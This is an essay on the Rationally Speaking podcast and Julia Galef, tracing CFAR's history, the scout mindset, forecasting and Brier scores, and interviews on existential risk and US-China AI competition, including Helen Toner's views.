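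The change of focus was also smaller than it looked. CFAR had already run a summer programme for MIRI in 2015, and in *What's going on at CFAR?*, Salamon (2025) wrote that most of its donations between 2012 and 2020 came from people worried about AI. At the workshops, she had paid most attention to participants who might help with AI safety or give money. "I was scared about AI risk, all the time," she wrote. So the AI agenda was part of CFAR throughout Galef's presidency, even though some classes covered everyday tasks such as opening one's post.

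In November 2019 police arrested four masked protesters at a CFAR alumni reunion. CFAR stopped running workshops in early 2020, after about 60, and "declared narrative bankruptcy" (CFAR's *About*, 2025). It resumed them in November 2025 with part-time instructors and a programme that is about two-thirds old material. The new classes emphasize pride in one's work and patient self-observation, and Salamon said she no longer wanted to do things "to" participants. Sabien, who had left by then, warned on LessWrong that he would not send friends or family, because he did not trust some of the staff to put participants first. He gave no details, and thought that earlier workshops had been fine in this respect for at least 95% of participants. In *Upcoming CFAR Workshop*, Davis_Kingsley and pregreene announced another workshop for autumn 2026.

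### Spock, surprise and the scout

Galef explained the distinction between epistemic and instrumental rationality to skeptics in November 2011, in a talk at Skepticon, a skeptics' conference in Missouri. She discussed the "Straw Vulcan", a character whom scriptwriters call logical but make foolish so that a more emotional colleague can be right. In one Star Trek episode, Mr. Spock expects a show of force to frighten off some hostile creatures. They attack instead, and he finds this illogical. Galef argued that a rational person would have predicted the attack, since anger is an ordinary reaction. Spock's beliefs about other people are inaccurate, which is a failure of epistemic rationality. A character who refuses to act until he has all the information fails at instrumental rationality, because waiting has drawbacks too.

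Galef gave her "straw Vulcan" talk six months before CFAR announced its name, and Pigliucci's first notice for the podcast had already mentioned the Vulcans in 2009. Skeptics could therefore hear the argument without CFAR, which still rejects the "straw Vulcan" in its opening session.

The dates also count against the idea that CFAR supplied the show's early episodes on bias. Episode 23, with Tavris on self-justification, came out in December 2010, before the first minicamp. Episodes 58, on intuition, and 61, on willpower, came out in the first half of 2012, just as CFAR was taking shape. The workshops do teach related material. A class called "Inner Simulator" teaches when to trust gut predictions and when to doubt them, and trigger-action planning lets people get things done with less willpower. But psychologists had studied expert intuition and self-control for decades, and the Greeks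 had a word, akrasia, for acting against one's better judgement. A shared reading list would explain the overlap at least as well as borrowing from CFAR.

Galef's surprise journal is closer to Yudkowsky's advice on LessWrong to notice when you are confused. She recommended writing down whatever surprises you, and why. Someone who dreads asking her manager for a favour, and gets an immediate yes, would record what she had expected and what happened. One such entry proves little, but five would suggest that she misjudges her manager, or people generally. The journal's advantage over trying to be open-minded is that surprise comes as soon as a belief fails, before one has time to explain the failure away. CFAR's 2025 programme includes "surprise logs", though these are about a person's own actions and reactions.

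In a 2016 TED talk, while still president of CFAR, Galef presented the idea that became her book. Her example was Alfred Dreyfus, a Jewish officer whom the French army convicted of spying in 1894. Investigators searched his home, found nothing, and concluded that he must have hidden the evidence. Georges Picquart, an officer who shared the common prejudice against Jews, later noticed that the spying had continued, and he sacrificed his career to pursue the case. Galef calls the investigators soldiers, who defend a belief, and Picquart a scout, who wants an accurate map. Psychologists call the soldier's habit motivated reasoning, which means judging evidence by whether one wants its conclusion to be true. Galef's contribution to this existing research was the pair of images and the claim that scouts differ from soldiers more in what they want than in intelligence or training.

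*The Scout Mindset* (2021) also offers thought experiments for catching motivated reasoning in oneself. In the "selective skeptic" test, readers imagine that the same evidence had supported the other side. Suppose a woman who loves coffee reads a survey which found that heavy coffee drinkers sleep badly. She reasonably objects that the survey was small, that people reported their own sleep, and that tired people may drink more coffee. She then imagines that the same survey had found that coffee drinkers sleep better. If she would have sent it to her friends without questioning it, her objections came from her love of coffee. They may still be correct, but then they count equally against the result she would have liked, and the survey should hardly change her view either way.

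The test can reveal unequal scrutiny, but unequal scrutiny is not always bias. Bayes' rule implies that people should demand more from a study that contradicts a great deal of good evidence. The reader still has to decide whether the difference comes from earlier evidence or from wanting a particular conclusion. CFAR's follow-up study is a good case to practise on. A skeptic who would reject a homeopathic clinic's survey of its own satisfied patients, with no control group, should ask how much weaker the same objection feels when applied to CFAR's study.

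Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, reviewed the book for The Wall Street Journal and called it "engaging and enlightening". He thought the scout mindset helped to explain why people get things wrong and then fail to change their minds. Shermer had been writing since the 1990s about why people believe strange things, so he needed little persuading. The psychologist Benjamin Lovett found the two mindsets a useful framework for his own profession, where the same person may have to assess a client objectively and argue on the client's behalf. But he did not accept Galef's claim that scouts make better advocates, writing that this is only sometimes true.

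## Interviews on AI and the long-term future after 2015, and the show's reception

Pigliucci's last episode as co-host, a live show at NECSS, came out on 21 April 2015. Less than two weeks later, Galef returned to a subject that had annoyed him in 2010, the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. Her guest, the physicist Sean Carroll, argued that it is probably right, and they discussed whether anyone could test it and whether it is simpler than its rivals. By that September, according to Rationally Speaking's episode list, she had also covered Newcomb's paradox, a decision puzzle popular on LessWrong, and Robert Aumann's theorem, which seems to imply that two rational people cannot go on disagreeing once they have shared what they know. Interviews about AI and the long-term future were rarer, and several focused on whether anyone can predict that future.

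### Can anyone predict the future?

In October 2015 the psychologist Philip Tetlock came on the podcast to explain superforecasting. Most people are poor at predicting political and economic events, but Tetlock found a small group of volunteers who were much better at it. His team won forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US government.

Forecasters in such tournaments give probabilities, so the organizers need a way of scoring them that doesn't reward bluffing. Tetlock used the Brier score. In its simplest form, for a question with a yes-or-no answer, it is:

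B = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecaster's probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Someone who says 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. If the true chance is 70%, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. She would expect 0.30 if she claimed certainty and 0.25 if she said 50%, so she does best by giving the probability she believes.

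Galef and Tetlock discussed how sure a forecaster should be of her own probabilities, and how far skill in one field carries over to another. The second problem matters more for AI. A forecast's Brier score can't be calculated until the outcome is known, and a forecaster who has done well on 200 questions about next year's elections and prices has not shown that she can say anything useful about 2100.

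The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a guest in August 2018, had created Metaculus, a site that pools predictions about science and technology, such as whether SpaceX will land on Mars by 2030. In the Rationally Speaking episode *Anthony Aguirre on "Predicting the future of science and tech, with Metaculus"* (2018), he and Galef discussed how to measure the site's accuracy and why he had not set it up as a traditional prediction market. In such a market, traders buy a contract that pays, say, a dollar if the event happens, so a price of 30 cents implies a probability of about 30%. Metaculus users enter their probabilities directly and earn points instead of money. One advantage is that they don't have to tie up money, whereas a trader betting on the Mars question in 2018 might have had to leave her money in the contract for twelve years. But money gives people a stronger reason to be right, and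 using points doesn't allow long-term questions to be scored any sooner.

In October 2016, Galef interviewed Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, on Rationally Speaking about what people can do now to affect whether humanity is still around in 1,000 years. She also raised a doubt that appears in the episode's description: whether there is any point in speculating about the far future, given our poor record of forecasting. She returned to this doubt in 2018 with his colleague Anders Sandberg, in an episode whose description calls it a "common objection".

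People in the field usually answer that some conclusions do not need a detailed forecast. Nobody can describe human life in the year 3000, but there will be none if humanity dies out before then. Preventing extinction would therefore affect the far future without anyone having to predict it. I find this convincing up to a point, but working out which actions today make extinction less likely still requires a forecast.

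Calculations about a very long future can also give strange results. Suppose that a trillion people will live if humanity survives, and that a donation lowers the risk of extinction by one in a billion. On average it saves 1,000 lives, more than almost any donation to a hospital would. If the reduction in risk is a thousand times smaller, assuming a thousand times as many future people gives the same result. In August 2017 Galef discussed this sort of reasoning with the philosopher Amanda Askell. Their example was Pascal's Wager, the argument that believing in God is rational because it requires little and might bring an enormous reward. Askell, who is not religious, thought the argument much harder to refute than most people suppose. They considered whether one may round a tiny probability down to zero, and whether to allow for the chance of a scam.

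The philosopher Toby Ord avoids the problem by arguing that the risk is not tiny. His book *The Precipice* (2020) put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six, and of one caused by AI at one in ten. Rationally Speaking's *Humanity on the precipice* (December 2021) names climate change, pandemics and AI among the existential risks. In it, Ord and Galef discussed how to estimate the probability of such risks and which ones people overrate. If Ord is even roughly right, common sense is enough to justify worrying, without a Pascalian argument.

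But his figures are judgements, and good forecasters disagree with them. 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* discusses a later tournament in which superforecasters gave much lower probabilities of catastrophe than experts did. Their record on short-term questions is a reason to take them seriously, but it doesn't prove them right, for the reason discussed with Tetlock six years earlier.

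### Helen Toner on China

In April 2019 Galef interviewed Helen Toner, who had recently returned from China and become director of strategy at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a new think tank at Georgetown University. The topics listed for the Rationally Speaking episode, *Misconceptions about China and artificial intelligence* (2019), include why the notion of an "AI arms race" is flawed and why measures of China's AI capabilities are overstated.

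Toner objected to an argument she kept hearing in Washington, that China has a built-in advantage in AI because AI systems need data and China has more people and weaker privacy controls. Galef had heard the same idea expressed as a comparison between data and oil. Toner thought each step was partly true, but that the argument treated consumer data as if it were the only kind. Records of what people buy don't help a system that reads satellite images, and the US has far more of those images. She thought the US was also ahead in data for self-driving cars.

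People often cited the statistic that China publishes more papers than the US on deep learning, the dominant technique in AI, and Galef then asked whether it was meaningful. Toner said that it contained some information but that people always quoted it without caveats, which she joked was "a very Rationally Speaking thing to say". She said some counts identified Chinese papers by the authors' surnames. Galef immediately saw the problem, since many people with Chinese surnames work at American AI companies. Anyone counting carefully still has to decide how to classify a Chinese citizen at an American university, and the total is a poor measure of quality. Incentives to publish also differ. Toner's partner, a chemistry student spending a month in Shanghai, had gathered that his professor's salary depended on how many papers the lab produced.

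In that exchange Galef supplied the statistic and Toner did most of the doubting. Their roles reversed when Toner described her conversations with Chinese AI scientists. She had had only about five substantial ones, which she warned was not many. The professors had shown little interest in how AI might affect society, telling her that it would be a good tool and that they hadn't thought about risks. Toner wondered whether Chinese people learn early that strong opinions about society are dangerous, or whether the professors were wary of a foreigner. Galef suggested that the Western debate about AI risk, which Elon Musk had amplified, might not have reached China. Toner replied that many of her Western conversations had taken place before that debate was widespread, and that scientists who dismissed the risk had still worried about something else, such as jobs. This was a good reply, because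 if Galef's explanation were enough, those Western scientists should have raised no concerns either.

The rationalists' own concern about AI came up only briefly. Galef asked whether CSET was more interested in existing technology, such as drones and deepfakes, or in possible "general superintelligence". Toner answered that CSET worked on whatever policymakers would find useful, which was mostly existing technology. Galef also asked whether the US government had been "agent-y" about AI, rationalist slang that she explained as planning ahead and taking steps towards one's goals. Toner thought it was a miracle when such a large bureaucracy managed that on any issue.

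On LessWrong, where a member posted long excerpts, readers argued about the evidence. One found the remark about surnames "unreasonably skeptical", since anyone counting papers can look up the authors' institutions. This reader cited the AI Index, an annual report that did this and counted a joint paper from Harvard and Oxford once for each country. Another reader answered with a fuller passage from the transcript, in which Toner says she had seen at least some measures that were wrong about this. A third brought up a dispute between the AI researchers Rich Sutton, who had argued that the methods that make the best use of computing power win in the end, and Max Welling, who had replied that data can matter just as much.

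Toner discussed the arms race more fully in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. She agreed that the US and China compete on AI, but said a race implies a finish line and no reward for coming second. That description would fit if the first country to build self-improving AI gained a permanent lead, but not if systems kept improving and spread through the economy. Toner thought it unclear which would happen. Treating the contest as a race could therefore lead governments to accept risks for a prize that may not exist. She also said that China was pursuing both practical applications and general AI, though she doubted that its leaders were as committed to general AI as companies like DeepSeek were.

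Officials showed an indifference similar to what she had met in 2019. She said the US sent technical experts to talks on AI in Geneva in 2024, while China sent people who specialized in handling Americans and knew almost nothing about AI.

Toner's 2019 views have held up unevenly. Chinese companies now make the best models that anyone can download, only some months behind the strongest American ones. Toner's complaint was about how people measured, but a listener who took "overstated" to mean that China would not be a serious competitor was wrong. Her doubts about data look sounder. The argument in Washington has since moved from data to computing power, and the US restricts exports of advanced chips to China. Toner told 80,000 Hours that keeping China from gathering large numbers of those chips is at least a reasonable thing to try if the aim is to stop it from building very advanced AI,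 though she complained that the stated aim kept changing.

### Friends, funders and guests

Galef told listeners that Toner was a friend. Galef's author biographies also list her as an adviser to OpenAI and as working with Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker close to effective altruism that had provided the money to start CSET. The OpenAI connection matters less here because Toner joined that company's board about two years after the interview. (In 2023 she was one of the four members who voted to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman.) Listeners can allow for the friendship, but the shared link to Open Philanthropy is at least as relevant, since an interviewer might go easy on an organisation that her own associates fund. Galef asked friendly questions about why CSET existed and what it was working on.

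Guests who worked, or had worked, for an organisation devoted to effective altruism or to humanity's long-term future did become more common. There were two in the 90 co-hosted episodes numbered 34 to 63 and 73 to 132. Rationally Speaking lists Holden Karnofsky, who discussed his charity evaluator GiveWell in 2011, and Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, who appeared in 2014. At least nine of 110 episodes from Galef's years as sole host had such a guest, among them Cotton-Barratt, Sandberg, Toner and Ord. Aguirre counts because, as Filan (2025) points out, he is behind the Future of Life Institute as well as Metaculus.

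The comparison is rough because it omits 42 co-hosted episodes and 21 later ones, and depends on which guests one counts. A looser definition would add the philosopher Peter Singer before 2015 and several journalists and philosophers afterwards. The comparison also exaggerates the change, because only about half of the co-hosted episodes had a guest. Among episodes with guests, the share rose from about 4% to about 8%, but with numbers this small, the increase could be due to chance.

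The decline in guests from the skeptic movement is clearer. In the co-hosted years, guests included Kendrick Frazier, the editor of Skeptical Inquirer, and Paul Offit on alternative medicine. Steven Novella and James Randi came on soon afterwards. Michael Shermer was Galef's second guest after Pigliucci left, but leading figures of the movement were rare from then on. Psychologists, economists and philosophers mostly took their place, although Galef still recorded episodes at NECSS in 2016 and 2017.

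She also invited guests who disagreed with her. In November 2020 she debated the Nobel laureate Angus Deaton on whether effective altruism can help the poor, according to Rationally Speaking's *Intellectual honesty, cryptocurrency, & more*. The final 20 episodes, which Rationally Speaking lists by title, are mostly about politics, economics and social questions. Only the Ord episode deals mainly with existential risk, though Kevin Esvelt's episode on dangerous biological research comes close.

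### What listeners made of it

Effective altruists remember the show for certain guests. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on Galef lists eleven, including Karnofsky, Ord, Sandberg, Singer, Tetlock and William MacAskill, a founder of the movement, but not Randi, Shermer, Neil deGrasse Tyson or Toner. New York magazine ran Benjamin Wallace's profile of Galef in April 2021, the month *The Scout Mindset* came out, so by then she was known outside both movements.

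None of the roughly 50 listener reviews on Podm8 mentions AI or existential risk. Reviewers praise Jonathan Haidt on morality, a critique of the Stanford prison experiment and Tania Lombrozo on explanation. Most are enthusiastic, and many want Galef to come back. People who review a podcast that has stopped are likely to be fans, so the reviews cannot show what the typical listener thought. But they do suggest that even devoted fans could follow the show for years without regarding it as one about AI.

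Some reviewers noticed the show's move away from skepticism. One liked the show but wrote that its title suggests a skeptics' podcast, and that it may have begun as one but was now closer to an interview show about academic research. Another thought the show had improved every year but missed the broader discussion that having two hosts had allowed. A lifelong skeptic complained that in the first episode the hosts treated disbelief in an afterlife as the rational position, when in his view reason cannot settle the question.

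The sharpest complaints were that Galef was too easy on guests she agreed with. Two listeners were dismayed that she let the writer Matt Yglesias argue for a US population of one billion without asking him a hard question about crowding or the environment. A third thought the show was at its best when she disagreed with a guest, and that she missed obvious lines of inquiry when she did not. One reviewer accused her of a bias towards industry and "big-tech" but gave no example. The milder criticism, that she was too easy on guests she agreed with, is plausible. It bears on the interview with Toner, a friend of hers, in which most of the doubts were about other people's claims. Other listeners said that she played devil's advocate well and challenged unsupported claims.

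The debate over rationalist influence on AI has since spread well beyond the podcast. In 2024, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argued that rationalism, transhumanism and effective altruism belong to a bundle of ideologies that is rooted in eugenics and drives the attempt to build general AI. Scott Alexander, who defended effective altruism in 2023, credited it with building AI safety from nothing into a field that leading scientists take seriously.
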